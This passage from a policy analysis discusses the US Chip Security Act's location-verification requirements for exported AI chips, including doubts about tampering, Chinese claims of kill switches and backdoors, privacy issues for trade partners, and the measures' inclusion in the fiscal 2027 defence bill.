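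Nvidia already sells something close to the basic technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips* describes software, available first for Blackwell chips, that uses Nvidia's servers to show customers which country a chip is in. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

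These examples are good evidence that location checks work when owners want to know where their chips are, but weaker evidence that they work when owners want to mislead the server. Alphabet designs its chips, runs its own data centers and has no reason to deceive itself. The industry association is therefore partly right that the method is untested, because these examples don't test its resistance to tampering, which is the difficult part. To address this, the amendment has Commerce study tampering, costs and new security weaknesses each year for several years, with the option of stricter mechanisms later.

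Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang also said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, Fortune reported. Smugglers can still ship systems that heavy by freight. In December 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

China objects that tracking could be a back door. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim. When senators moved to add the chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply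 chains, as Chow reported.

A location check doesn't require a way to shut down a chip. But the suspicion has some basis, since Foster's original plan did include stopping unlicensed chips from starting. Huizenga's text provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a limit on where the chip will run, or a physical change to the hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce might still be able to require a kill switch under another law. A clear ban would be a better answer to buyers in China and elsewhere.

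The difficulty for trade partners is that an American agency would be monitoring equipment on their territory. A Malaysian or French company might have to disclose its customers to Washington even where local privacy law restricts such disclosure. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how the rules apply in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws, and to be flexible where those laws make it necessary. It also requires Commerce to consider looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms. For a Malaysian bank that now needs a licence for 100 chips, a location check could be worth accepting in return for faster approval.

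Supporters answer most of these objections by saying that the technology already exists and that smuggling is the larger danger. Moolenaar told Reuters that his committee had "strong bipartisan support" for building location tracking into powerful AI chips. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, called on-chip location verification a "creative solution" worth exploring. The evidence so far supports them on locating an honest owner's chip, but how much smuggling the checks would stop depends on the audits and penalties behind them.

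### The chip measures in the 2027 defence bill

Supporters attached the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 because Congress passes a defence bill every year. By mid-July, Senate negotiators planned to include it along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In a letter summarised by American Compass, a conservative think tank, supporters urged Congress to keep all three in the final bill.

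Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which includes chip-tracking requirements, on 8 December. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

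The compromise is the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its tracking provisions may differ from Huizenga's June amendment, since negotiators changed at least one other chip measure. Chris McGuire said they had softened the MATCH Act, although it would still stop several critical chipmaking tools that use US technology from going to China.

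The sponsors had already relaxed the Chip Security Act before December. Foster's 2025 plan would have given Commerce six months to write the rules, while Huizenga's version allows a year. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the bill required Commerce to mandate verification only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, so Commerce could satisfy the law with weak mechanisms if it had recommended them.

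Commerce could also waive the requirements altogether if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

The remote-access licence requirement that McGuire described might add little at first, because BIS's November 2026 rule may already satisfy some or all of it. But a statutory requirement would be harder for a later administration to drop than a rule.

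If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 with Huizenga's deadlines intact, Commerce would have to give Congress its recommendations by late July 2027 and a proposed rule by late September. Exporters might not have to use the new mechanisms until the end of 2027. At the pace of recent sales, suppliers would ship millions more AI chips before then.
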